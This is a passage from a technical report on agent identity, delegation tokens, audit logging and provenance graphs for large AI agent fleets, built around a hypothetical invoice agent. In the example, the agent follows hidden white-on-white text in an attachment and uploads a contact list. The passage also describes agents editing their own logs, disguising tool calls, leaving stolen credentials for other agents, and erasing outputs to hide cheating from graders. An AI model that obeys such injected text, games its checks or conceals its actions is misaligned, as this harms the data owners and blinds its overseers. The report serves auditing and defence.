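The first "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the sub-agent is using. The outermost "act" (actor) is the program presenting the token now, and the most deeply nested one acted first. The issuer is the company's authorisation server, the audience is the document store, and the scope allows the holder to read files. The server issued the token at 10:17:40, two seconds before the download, and it expires 60 seconds later. If the store logs these fields, its record becomes much more useful:

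```
<110>Oct  7 10:17:42 docs01 docstore: user=rpell action=download
file=/customers/1187/contacts.csv status=ok token=e41c7a
actor=run-61650-a prior=run-61650,orchestrator
```

An investigator can now distinguish Pell's own download on 6 October from the one a sub-agent made with her authority the next day, and can see how the sub-agent got that authority.

Under the standard, the store must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Jones and colleagues class any earlier actors in the chain as "informational only". If the company learns that someone has taken over the orchestrator, a store that follows the standard can't refuse tokens just for listing the orchestrator as an earlier actor. The company would have to make the authorisation server stop issuing those tokens.

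For attribution, a record of the delegation chain is enough, because an investigator only needs the names. But no access decision depends on those names, so a mistake in the chain can go unnoticed for months. The authorisation server signs the whole token and the earlier actors add no signatures of their own, so a reader has to trust that the server recorded each step correctly. The length of the chain also doesn't reliably show how many programs took part, because the standard doesn't specify what happens when the same program exchanges a token twice, and some servers list it twice.

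Cancelling a token may not cancel the tokens that came from it, because under the standard an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Pell withdraws her permission at 10:17:41, the sub-agent's token could still work until 10:18:40 unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation. A minute's delay may be acceptable, but this is a serious weakness if the token lasts all day.

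### What an agent's identity should refer to

"Agent identity" can mean the identity of several different things. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID with two parts, an identifier for one particular instance of an AI system and a set of attributes attached to it. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to a single plane and leads to that plane's maintenance history. Attributes can include the system's documentation, earlier incidents and the instance's relationships to other instances. For run 61650, the company could record the following:

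| Identity of | Example | What it lets an investigator do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version of the language model | Find other agents with the same flaw | Countless unrelated runs use the same model |
| Configuration | Invoice agent, version 14 of its instructions and tools | Check whether a recent change caused the problem | All the runs started with that version |
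| Run | run-61650 | Find the task and the text that the run read | Who wanted the work |
| User | rpell | Ask the person what she requested | Whether she or a program acted |
| Owner | The team that maintains the invoice agent | Get the agent fixed or stopped | Which run went wrong |

Chan and colleagues define an instance by its user and its context window, the text that the model is working with. Under this definition, regenerating a chatbot's answer creates a new instance. An instance is narrower than an agent run, since an orchestrator could clear a run's context halfway through and let the run continue. An investigator looking for a hidden instruction might want an identifier for each instance, but most logging systems have no natural point at which to assign one.

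The link between a parent and its sub-agents matters more in practice. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an instance to run an influence campaign, and the instance creates many others that each target one person. If each instance's ID leads back to the original, an investigator who finds one instance can find the rest.

An identifier also has to lead to somebody who can answer for the run. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding. It involves verifying the identity of a person or company, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. An agent's ID could keep the person's name private until somebody has good reason to ask for it, much as other drivers can see a car's licence plate but only some authorities can look up the owner.

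*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) divides identity and delegation information among three tokens. The first is the ordinary token a person gets when signing in. The second describes the agent, and can contain anything from a bare identifier to a full account of its abilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, in which the person authorises the agent to act. It refers to the other two tokens, so a service can check that all three belong together. It also has an expiry time, and can include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where services can report what the agent does.

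Under this design the person signs the delegation token. Pell could reasonably sign one when she passes on a customer's question, but not for each of the 100 runs the fleet starts every minute. South and colleagues also warn that people who see too many permission requests approve them without reading. In a large fleet, a person would more likely authorise a kind of task once, and the orchestrator would obtain tokens for individual runs by exchange. The records would then show that Pell authorised invoice questions in general, which is weaker evidence than her signature for this particular question.

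How much the token protects the company depends on its scope. The token above allows its holder to read files, which includes downloading contacts.csv. Limiting the run to customer 1187 wouldn't have helped, because the contact list is in that customer's folder. The scope would have to be something like "invoices of customer 1187". South and colleagues consider plain language alone too ambiguous to enforce. They suggest letting a language model translate a plain-language instruction into precise rules about files and tools, which the user then reviews and conventional software can check.

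For the riskiest actions, the company could ask Pell for approval before the agent proceeds. Auth0 describes a sign-in method in which an agent requests permission to export a customer list, the user gets a phone notification, and the agent receives a token for the export only if the user agrees. The logs then contain the request and the user's answer. But run 61650 lasts three minutes, so Pell might not look at her phone in time.

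### Why launch records must outlive the runs

Every identifier so far is just a name. To make "run-61650" useful in January, the company needs a registry that still contains an entry for it. The orchestrator could write something like this before starting each run:

| Field | Entry for run 61650 |
|---|---|
| Run and parent | run-61650, started by the orchestrator |
| Identities | SPIFFE name, pod UID, identifiers of tokens issued |
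| Requested by | rpell, with a reference to her message |
| Agent | Invoice agent, instructions version 14, model version, list of tools |
| Owner | Finance systems team |
| Start and end | 10:16:30 to 10:19:30 on 7 October |
| Reason it ended | Task completed |

The orchestrator should write the entry before the run starts and add the last details when it finishes, because a run that crashes or breaks out of its container might otherwise leave no entry. The entry should also record why the run ended, because the outside researchers who studied OpenAI's agents couldn't tell why many of the runs had stopped.

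The registry has to last at least as long as the audit records that refer to it. If the company keeps its document store's logs for a year but deletes launch records after 30 days, nobody will be able to look up the names in log records older than 30 days. Chan and colleagues ask how long an ID should remain accessible after an instance stops. They mention storage capacity as a limit and point to banks, which have to keep records for fixed periods. Storage is a minor problem for the example fleet. Its registry has one entry for every 50 audit records and, at a generous 1,000 bytes an entry, would grow by 144 MB a day, or about 53 GB a year.

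SPIRE's own list of registrations can't replace the registry. SPIRE uses the list to decide who gets an identity now, and operators can set entries to expire so that the server deletes them. The documentation describes this deletion as data management and warns that it isn't a security feature. SPIRE can also log what it does, but its audit log is off by default. SPIRL's *Audit Logging (OCSF)* describes a commercial workload identity server whose audit log is also off by default. A company that leaves either log off could issue 144,000 identities a day and keep no record of them. Even with the log on, the commercial server only writes events to its standard output, and the operator has to arrange for them to reach the SIEM.

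### Products and standards in 2026

According to Scalzi, Microsoft gives managed agents an Entra Agent ID, which comes with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score, and connects its security, directory and administration products. An analyst who gets an alert about an agent can therefore find the team behind it. The identity appears to belong to the agent rather than to each run. Run 61650 and the other 143,999 runs that day would share it unless the company registered them separately.

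Much of the work outside individual vendors' products is still at the proposal stage. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) extends the standard sign-in token with fields for the agent's model, version, provider and instance, and for which user delegated to it and why. Its sample token, for an assistant that can read and draft email, lasts 24 hours. That may suit a personal assistant, but it is 480 times as long as one of the example fleet's runs.

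Two drafts submitted to the IETF try to fill gaps in token exchange. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that there is no common format for describing an actor in different kinds of OAuth token, and no common way for a service to announce that it can process such a description. The draft also adds a field for the type of actor, so that software could distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary service. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say the existing standard lacks rules that would let different companies' software preserve, extend and check a chain of actors in the same way, and they define six profiles for doing so.

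An IETF working group formed in 2024 is also developing standards for workload identity across several systems. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes a project and asks for comments, so it contains nothing for organisations to comply with yet.

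| Work | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | IETF Proposed Standard | January 2020 |
| Entra Agent ID | In use for agents that Microsoft's tools manage | As of November 2026 |
| OIDC-A | Research proposal | September 2025 |
| NCCoE concept paper | Proposal for a project | February 2026 |
| McGuinness | Individual draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, due to expire on 17 December 2026 | 15 June 2026 |

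Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its author replaces it. Both of these drafts are intended to become standards, but the IETF has approved neither, so a company that builds on one today should expect to change its software later. The drafts' authors include staff of Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, which suggests that large companies have run into the problem.

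Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace an agent's important actions to whoever authorised them, limit those actions to what the authoriser delegated, and contest them afterwards. In their review, which runs to mid-2026, they found few documented deployments that reliably support all three from end to end.

### Whether the systems can keep up with the fleet

The example fleet needs 6,000 ÷ 3,600 = 1.7 new identities a second, which is not a demanding rate. SPIFFE's documentation gives limits and sizing figures to compare with it:

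| What the fleet might need | Amount | SPIRE's documented figure |
|---|---|---|
| One identity for each run | 1.7 a second | Limit of 500 signatures a second from one network address |
| A new token for each action | 83 a second | The same limit |
| A separate machine for each run | 1.7 new machines a second | Limit of one new machine a second from one network address |
| Registrations for live runs only | 300 | Sizing guidance for up to 10,000 workloads |
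| Registrations kept for a day | 144,000 | The same guidance |

Signing would use a small part of the default limit, even if every action needed a new token. Operators can change the limits, which don't measure how fast a server can work. A company could exceed the machine limit if it gave every run its own virtual machine and routed them all through one address, because it would start machines faster than SPIRE would accept them.

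Registrations are a more likely bottleneck. For 10,000 workloads on 100 machines, SPIFFE recommends four servers, each with 16 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, as an order-of-magnitude guide. The fleet stays well below that size if it removes registrations promptly, but would exceed 10,000 in under two hours if it never removed them. It would also make about 3.3 registration changes a second, counting both additions and removals. The guidance says to consider how often registrations change but gives no figures, and it identifies the database as the usual bottleneck. The company would have to test whether its setup can handle this rate before relying on it.

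It makes sense to give the invoice agent one lasting entry in the employee directory, with an owner, and to record its individual runs in the launch registry. If every run had a directory entry, the fleet would add 53 million entries a year, each with an owner to assign and permissions to review.

The default lifetimes are more of a problem than the issuing rate. If each run gets a one-hour certificate when it starts, 6,000 certificates are valid at any moment, but 5,700 of them belong to runs that have ended. Reducing the lifetime to four minutes, which SPIRE allows for each registration, cuts that 5,700 to about 100.

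### When someone steals a token

The sub-agent's token is a bearer token, so a service accepts it from whoever presents it. If run 61700 obtains a copy, the document store will log run 61700's actions under run-61650-a. In July, OpenAI's agents left stolen ordinary credentials on a message board for others to use. If those had been delegation tokens, their use would have produced detailed records naming the wrong runs.

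Chan and colleagues call the use of a stolen ID "instance spoofing", and distinguish it from altering an ID on its way to a service or forging a new one. A digital signature protects against alteration and forgery, but a stolen token still has a valid signature. The usual defence is to bind the token to a private key, so that the caller must also prove it has the key. The March 2026 version of *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* sets out how this binding should apply to the program presenting a token and to the earlier actors in the delegation chain.

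The key must be kept where the agent can't read it, such as in a separate program that signs requests for it. Otherwise a hidden instruction in an invoice could cause the run to send its key along with its token. Binding doesn't prevent the run from misusing its own token, for example by following an instruction to download the contact list, but the log would at least name the right run.

Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token can trade it for new ones if the authorisation server doesn't require a program to identify itself before an exchange.

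### Several agents in one process

SPIRE identifies processes, but many agent frameworks start a sub-agent by calling a function inside a program that is already running, so ten sub-agents may share one process. SPIRE would give all ten the same identity because the operating system reports one set of properties for the whole process.

A company can start each sub-agent in its own process or pod, which adds some delay and uses more memory, or it can let the framework label the sub-agents itself. With framework labels, the log would contain a process identity that SPIRE had checked and a sub-agent name that only the framework had supplied. This is good enough for tracing honest mistakes. But an attacker who controls the process also controls the labels, and could make one sub-agent's actions appear under another's name.

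A model provider may also process requests from several agent instances together on the same hardware, as Chan and colleagues note. No check on the machine could separate those instances, so their identities have to come from the software that sends the requests.

### Services that ignore the actor

The document store's log won't show that an agent acted if the store records only the token's subject field, "rpell". RFC 8693 specifies how a service should use the actor in access decisions, but it doesn't require the service to log the actor. A product written before its developers had heard of delegation tokens may well accept one and discard the delegation chain, in which case its log would look the same as it would under impersonation.

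Pell's company can test whether each service logs the actor by sending it a request from a known run and checking what appears in the SIEM, since the parser could also drop the field. If a service can't log the actor, the company can put a gateway in front of it that records the chain before passing on the request. Auth0 recommends sending a stable run ID through every step, from the request for approval to the final call, which would let an investigator match the gateway's record to the service's.

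Outside services are harder to change. If the run uses Pell's account at a software company that supports only ordinary user tokens, the run's actions will appear under Pell's name in that company's log. To identify the run, her own company then has to rely on its record of which run obtained the token and when, and it might be unable to distinguish two runs that used her account in the same minute.

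### Chains that cross organisations

Within one company, everyone can trust the same authorisation server and look up names in the same registry. But suppose run 61650 asks a courier company's agent where a parcel is, and that agent asks a warehouse's agent. The courier has to decide whether to trust a token from Pell's company. SPIFFE federation lets two organisations exchange the information needed to check each other's certificates. The courier can then confirm that a request came from spiffe://example.com/agents/run-61650.

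The courier still can't interpret the name because it can't see the registry, much as Hugging Face couldn't look up OpenAI's hostname in July. Federation would at least show the courier which company to ask. Pell's company would then need to have kept the launch record and be willing to share it.

Sharing the chain also reveals information companies may want to keep private, such as employees' names, suppliers and how they divide up work. Some profiles in the draft by Prasad and colleagues disclose the whole chain, while others disclose part of it or only the current actor. Naming only the current actor protects the most information but leaves the warehouse with the least evidence if something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest having a trusted intermediary hold the identity information, which could let an investigator obtain the names without every company in the chain receiving them.

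An agent ID is also useful only if other organisations recognise it, and nothing forces an operator to use one, so an attacker will leave it out. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in which services still admit agents without IDs but could, for example, let them make fewer financial transactions. Such a limit would give honest operators a reason to identify their agents, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face identify the July attackers, because they used other people's credentials.

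## What an agent's audit record contains and how records are linked

With a delegation token, the document store's log can show that a sub-agent of run 61650 downloaded contacts.csv on Ruth Pell's authority. It doesn't show what Pell had asked for, what the run had read by then, or which rule allowed the download. An analyst learned the reason for Pell's own download on 6 October by phoning her. Analysts can't question run 61650 after it ends, so the company has to record this information during the run.

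### One complete record

Suppose the company sends its agents' tool calls through a gateway, a program that checks each call before passing it to the tool. For the download, the gateway could write this record (the field names are invented):

```
{
  "record_id": "r5",
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:17:42Z",
  "recorded_by": "tool-gateway-2",
  "phase": "after",
  "trace_id": "t-58e1",
  "parent_id": "r4",
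  "run": "run-61650-a",
  "token_id": "e41c7a",
  "delegation_chain": ["rpell", "orchestrator",
                       "run-61650", "run-61650-a"],
  "task": {"type": "invoice question", "request": "msg-20418"},
  "agent": {"name": "invoice agent", "instructions": "14",
            "model": "example-model-3.1"},
  "tool": "docstore.download",
  "arguments": {"file": "/customers/1187/contacts.csv"},
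  "policy": {"decision": "allow", "rule": "files:read"},
  "inputs": [{"record": "r4", "sha256": "77c0..."}],
  "result": {"status": "ok", "bytes": 2411724, "sha256": "9b1f..."}
}
```

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Record ID, time | Which event is this, and when did it happen? |
| Recorded by, phase | Which program wrote the record, and did it write it before or after the action? |
| Trace ID, parent ID | Which task does the event belong to, and what led to it? |
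| Run, token ID | Which run acted, and with which credential? |
| Delegation chain | On whose authority, and through which programs? |
| Task | What had the person asked for? |
| Agent | Which model and which version of the instructions? |
| Tool, arguments | What exactly did the run ask for? |
| Policy | Did a rule allow it, and which one? |
| Inputs | What had the run read when it chose this action? |
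| Result | Did it work, and what came back? |

The policy field shows that the download broke no rule, because the token's scope was broad enough to allow it. Without this field, an investigator might waste time trying to work out how the download got around the access controls.

The inputs field lists the text that was in the model's context when it chose the action. The sub-agent had received only an instruction from run 61650, and record r4 contains that instruction. The field refers to the record instead of copying the text, which may be long or contain personal data, but the company then has to keep the text somewhere else. The "sha256" value is a message digest, which an investigator can use to confirm that a document is the one the run read, but not to reconstruct the document. The digest is enough for an email attachment still in Pell's mailbox, but not for a web page that has since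 changed.

The phase field matters when something fails halfway through an action. If the gateway writes records only after each action, a crash can leave an action with no record, but records written only beforehand can't include the result. Writing both is safest, though it would double the example fleet's 7.2 million records a day.

### Four proposed formats

Without shared field names, a SIEM would need a new parser for each company, and records from two companies would be hard to combine. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an architecture in which the user's software, the agent and every service record their own part of the work. Each request carries an audit context, a small set of identifiers used to join the records later. Companies that need stronger evidence can also register records with an independent log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) instead specifies a single record format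 with twelve mandatory fields. Both are internet drafts, so they are only proposals.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how programs report on their own operations, mainly to help developers find faults and delays. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) defines common fields for security events. According to AWS, OCSF added fields for AI in version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026.

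| Format | How it identifies the run | How it identifies the person behind the work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Agent and trace identifiers | "On behalf of" field and delegation chain | Draft of 7 September 2026 |
| Sharif | Session identifier | No general field | Draft of 19 August 2026 |
| OpenTelemetry | Conversation identifier, when available | No field in its agent conventions | In development |
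| OCSF's AI fields | Optional session information | A role, such as "user" | Released |

Both drafts give each record a parent, but they define it differently. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample record of an action, the parent is the record that motivated the action, such as the user's request. In Sharif's format, the parent is the previous record in the session. Sharif's parent field therefore shows the order of events but not their causes, and software that mixed the two formats could produce a misleading chain.

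Sharif requires the software to record an agent's refusal before the refused action would have run, because a record written later can't show that the check came first. In a record written beforehand, the outcome "success" means only that the agent had permission to proceed. An investigator who searches for successful actions without checking the phase, meaning whether the record was written before or after the action, will also find some that later failed.

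OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* suits debugging better than auditing. The only details a program must report for every call to an agent are the type of operation and the AI provider. It should add the agent's name, version and conversation if it has them. Prompts and outputs are not recorded by default, and the documentation warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. The conventions for calling an agent have no field for who delegated the work or whether a rule allowed it. They also allow sampling, in which a system keeps only some of the reports. Sampling is fine for measuring delays, but it could discard the only record of what run 61650 did. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) notes that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

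According to *ai operation*, a reference page from the security data software company Tenzir, OCSF's AI fields have two optional parts, one describing the model and the other describing the message. Tenzir's *message context* lists the roles a record can assign, including user, agent, tool and orchestrator. These roles help to separate agents from people, but they don't distinguish between the 300 live runs in the example fleet, which all have the role "agent".

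SIEM vendors also have their own formats. Google Cloud's *Ai* describes an object for an AI system involved in an event, with a session identifier and a list of owners. The object could hold "run-61650" as the session identifier and the finance systems team as an owner, so the SIEM wouldn't need to treat the run as a user or a device.

A company building its log now could use OCSF's or OpenTelemetry's field names where they exist and add its own fields for the delegation chain, policy decision and inputs. It might have to rename those fields later, but that is much easier than recovering information it never recorded.

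### Where to make the record

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company recorded the actions of a coding agent called Cursor on its developers' machines. Cursor can run an outside program at certain points, called hooks, such as the start of a session, before and after a shell command, and the start of a sub-agent. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines for the hooks to run. At each hook, the script logs the time, user, machine, model, session, tool, and command or file, and Elastic's collector sends the entry to its SIEM.

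In its first two months, the system recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. The number of actions was lower, because one shell command can trigger several hooks. The example fleet would produce 13 million records in less than two days. Elastic learned that its agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, and that they used more than 300 external tool servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Before this, the company's list of such servers had included only those that people remembered to mention.

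The hooks distinguished an agent's commands from the developer's, which security software on the same machines couldn't do. That software monitors the operating system, where the two look the same because the agent works under the developer's account. A hook runs only when the agent acts, so the commands it records are the agent's.

But a hook misses whatever happens inside a command. If the agent runs a project's tests, the hook records only "npm test", even though the tests may start dozens of programs and contact other machines. Elastic also chose not to record prompts, model responses or the contents of files. This made the system easier for its engineers to accept, but a hidden instruction would show up in the record only through the actions it caused.

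The agent may also be able to change the log. On macOS, the developer's account owns the file, which stays writable until the collector has sent its contents. Elastic warns that developers could alter it, but an agent with shell access normally has the same permissions. A hidden instruction could lead the agent to delete lines.

Even without interference, records can go missing. Elastic's script approves each action before trying to log it, so a logging fault never stops a developer's work. Cursor reads its hook settings only at startup. During the rollout, Elastic's deployment software reported success everywhere, but no records arrived because people hadn't restarted Cursor.

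| Where the record is made | What it can include | What it misses | How the agent can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, sub-agents | What a command does after it starts | May be able to edit or switch off the log |
| At a tool gateway | The tool, arguments, policy decision and result | Actions that bypass the gateway; the model's reasoning, unless the agent sends it | Chooses the arguments and can disguise them |
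| In the operating system | Programs, files and network connections | The task; whether a person or an agent was responsible, if they share an account | Little, unless it gains administrator rights |
| At the receiving service | The request as it arrived and its result | Everything that led to the request | Chooses the contents of the request and which credential to present |

Suppose run 61650's second sub-agent had sent the contact list with a program it wrote itself, instead of with an approved upload tool. The gateway would record the command that started the program, and the operating system would record a connection to files.example.net. An investigator would need both records to see that the agent's command caused the upload.

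Kühlewind and Birkholz want every service to record requests as it receives them, so that an auditor doesn't have to trust the account of the agent under examination. They acknowledge that this design doesn't help if a hostile service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

For most companies, a gateway is probably the best place to start logging. It can attach the run's identity and the policy decision to each call, and if it runs separately from the agent, the agent can't edit the gateway's log. Records from inside the agent are still useful for reconstructing what it read. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) observes that current agent frameworks log inconsistently, and proposes a logging function that runs automatically before and after each action. Yu wants this audit trail to preserve the reason for an action, but the sample code records only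 the time, the session, the function's name, the stage it had reached, and any error details.

### From trace identifiers to a provenance graph

When the orchestrator gives Pell's question to run 61650, it creates the trace identifier t-58e1 and sends it with the task. Every program that receives the trace identifier writes it in its own records and includes it in any call it makes. Each call also includes the identifier of the record that led to it, which the next program stores as the parent.

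Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest carrying these values in the headers of web requests or inside the access token. Headers are simpler, but a caller can put anything in them, including another run's trace identifier. The agent can't alter the values in a signed token, but if a run uses one token for several calls, those calls will all have the same parent.

Parent links produce a tree of calls. Adding links from each action to the data it used turns the tree into a provenance graph. For run 61650, the graph could come from these seven records:

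| Record | Time | Event | Parent | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 10:16:30 | Run 61650 receives Pell's message, with the customer's question and an attachment | (none) | (none) |
| r2 | 10:16:48 | The run opens the attachment | r1 | r1 |
| r3 | 10:17:20 | The run lists the customer's files | r1 | r1, r2 |
| r4 | 10:17:39 | The run tells sub-agent a to download contacts.csv | r1 | r1, r2, r3 |
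| r5 | 10:17:42 | Sub-agent a downloads the file | r4 | r4 |
| r6 | 10:17:48 | The run tells sub-agent b to send the file to files.example.net | r1 | r1, r2, r3, r5 |
| r7 | 10:17:51 | Sub-agent b sends the file | r6 | r5, r6 |

Suppose the SIEM raises an alert about the unusual destination in r7. An investigator can work backwards:

1. The parent of r7 is r6, so sub-agent b was following an instruction from run 61650.
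2. When the run gave that instruction, it had four inputs: Pell's message, the attachment, the list of files and the contact list.
3. A text search finds "files.example.net" in only one of them, the attachment.
4. The attachment is a copy of an invoice. It contains white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to send the customer's contact list to that address "for verification".

The parent links alone would have led the investigator from r6 to Pell's message, which contained nothing harmful. The investigator found the attachment because the gateway had recorded the run's inputs, which many logs omit. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the dependencies.

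The text search worked because the run copied the address exactly. If the hidden text had given the address in an encoded form, the search would have failed and the investigator would have had to read all four inputs. Finding the address in the attachment shows where it came from, but not why the run followed the hidden text.

An investigator can also follow the graph forwards. If the attacker sent the same attachment to other employees, a search for its digest will find every run that opened it, including runs that ignored the instruction.

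Passing the audit context to another company reveals the names in the delegation chain and the size and structure of the work. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier before the context leaves the organisation.

### Dependency explosion

Provenance graphs are older than AI agents and have a well-known weakness that security researchers call dependency explosion. The operating system can record that a program read a thousand files and then sent a message, but not which files affected the message. The graph therefore has to connect the message to all thousand files to avoid missing any that did.

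Suppose the company runs its invoice agents one after another in a single process that stays up all day. The process handles 480 three-minute runs, each of which reads ten documents and then sends one reply. A graph based only on the process connects the first reply to ten documents, the second to 20 and the last to 4,800. Of the 1,154,400 links in total, only 4,800 connect a reply to documents from its own run, and the other 99.6% are false.

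The usual remedy is to divide the process's work into units, such as one request or one pass through a program's main loop, and connect each output only to the inputs in its own unit. For conventional software, someone has to find where these units begin and end, which may mean analysing or changing the program. A short agent run is already a unit with a recorded start and end. If each run gets a fresh process and no memory from earlier runs, the graph for each reply contains ten documents without further work.

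Short runs therefore make dependency explosion much easier to control, but they don't eliminate it. Within a run, everything the model has read can affect its next action, and by the fiftieth action its context may hold 49 earlier results. Sub-agents help if they start with an empty context. In the example, sub-agent a saw only one instruction, so there was only one place to look for the cause of its download.

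Runs can also affect each other through shared files or memory. If each run reads notes from three earlier runs, tracing back five steps can lead to as many as 363 earlier runs. The agents in OpenAI's July incident were separate runs, but they shared a message board. A graph that treated the board as a single object would link every agent that read it to everything posted before the agent read it. Recording each message as a separate object, along with who read it, would remove most of these false links.

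### What an auditor can decide from the records

Nian and colleagues ask what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible conclusion about an agent's action. They propose five requirements, or dimensions. The examples here apply them to run 61650:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log includes the download but not the file's name |
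| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the gateway blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The log has no field for a person's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names sub-agent a but not the run that instructed it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Somebody could have edited the log unnoticed |

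Most dimensions are measured in two ways, because a log can include every event but lack important details. For example, if a log lists all 50 of a run's tool calls without their arguments, it covers 100% of the actions, but an investigator can't properly reconstruct any of them.

The paper also proves that when records lack a field needed to check a rule, software can't determine from the log whether a run followed it. For example, a rule might require a person's approval before customer data leaves the company. If none of the relevant records has a field for approval, the answer is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", and logging more events in the same format won't change that. A company should therefore write down the rules it will want to check before it chooses its fields.

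Nian and colleagues compared 11 earlier works, including safety benchmarks, runtime checks, audit frameworks and a survey of 17 monitoring tools. None covered all five dimensions, and only two had any protection against tampering. These ratings are based on what each publication describes, so they don't show how commercial products perform.

The paper's scan of public code is weaker evidence. A program that analyses code without running it reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, and 64% of them involved tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. The researchers call this a lower bound on the problem, but only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence category. The scan also didn't measure the quality of audit records, and a tool that accepts unsafe input may still have an excellent log.

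The test of Aegis, a tool gateway, is more useful. Aegis examines each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median delay, a three-minute run with 50 calls in the example fleet would take about 0.4 seconds longer. At 83 calls a second, the gateway would be handling fewer than one call at a time on average, although bursts could cause longer delays.

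Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The paper presents this as evidence that such a gateway is practical, but 1.2% is a high rate for a large fleet. At that rate, the example fleet would have about 86,000 false alarms a day. If false alarms were independent, 45% of 50-call runs would have at least one harmless call interrupted (1 − 0.988⁵⁰). A company could use the gateway mainly to write records and let it block only a few dangerous kinds of action. Aegis only partly solves attribution, because it records the program that made the call and its session but not the full delegation chain.

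Another experiment tested whether investigators can identify agents when the logs are missing. The method adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's text as the model generates it, somewhat like a watermark. An auditor who holds the key can look for these patterns in the text. With four to six agents working together, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct agent. In a test without any agent identifiers, its agent-level score was only 22% to 24%, while the comparison methods scored 0% to 4%.

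That low score is hard to interpret. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the other methods scored well below that, so the measure probably requires more than picking the right agent. The method identifies who wrote a piece of text, so it would not help with run 61650's download, which left no text from the agent to examine.

The researchers helped develop the tools that produced all three sets of evidence. They acknowledge this, and that they haven't audited a working system from start to finish. Their work makes a good case for using the five dimensions as a checklist and for the low overhead of making records at a gateway, but it doesn't establish that a company with these records could resolve a real dispute.

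### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can include it. Suppose that before record r6, the agent in run 61650 wrote that it would send the contact list next because the invoice contained a request to send it for verification. An investigator would naturally take this as the explanation for r6.

The reasoning is good evidence because it mentions the attachment and comes before the upload, but it isn't proof. The model generated that text, and a model can leave out an important influence or give a reason that merely sounds plausible. Asking the same model after the run would only produce a new explanation from a different run.

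In the July 2026 incident, the agents' written reasoning pointed to a different motive from the one Hugging Face had inferred, and the messages on the board made that explanation more convincing. But some agents had disguised their tool calls, so an agent's own account can mislead an investigator. Records from a gateway or a receiving service provide an independent check.

An investigator can also test an explanation by experiment. Using a harmless copy of the document store, the company could run the invoice agent 100 times with the original attachment and 100 times with the hidden text removed. If the agent uploaded the contact list in 38 of the first 100 runs and none of the second 100, that would show that the hidden text can cause the upload. Together with the records, this result would be strong evidence that the hidden text caused the upload under investigation.

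This experiment requires the exact model version, instructions and inputs, which is another reason to record them. OpenTelemetry also has fields for the model's randomness settings, including the seed (a number that starts its random choices). According to its documentation, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely, so the company would still need many runs. If the provider has withdrawn that model version, the company can no longer do the experiment properly and has to rely on what it recorded at the time.

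## Making records hard to alter, forge or leave out

The explanation of run 61650's upload depends on seven records. If somebody deletes r2, which shows the run opening the attachment, the investigator can no longer tell where the hidden text came from. If somebody deletes r7, which records the upload, there may never be an investigation. Stored digests offer little protection because the same administrators at Pell's company manage both the logs and the digests.

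| Who might interfere | What they might do |
|---|---|
| An outsider who has broken in | Delete the entries that show the break-in |
| An administrator | Rewrite an embarrassing entry or invent an approval |
| The agent | Edit a log it can write to, disguise an action, or act where nothing records it |
| The company that runs the log | Show one version to a customer and another to an insurer |

OpenAI reviewed its models behind the July incident and found that they had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that an automatic grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The models described these attempts openly in their written reasoning, which presumably made them easier to find. But OpenAI could count only the attempts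 it noticed, and it would be least likely to notice one that completely succeeded.

If an agent disguises a tool call before the log records it, the log accurately records a misleading call. The disguised calls that the outside researchers found are therefore consistent with OpenAI's statement about the logs.

### Hash chains

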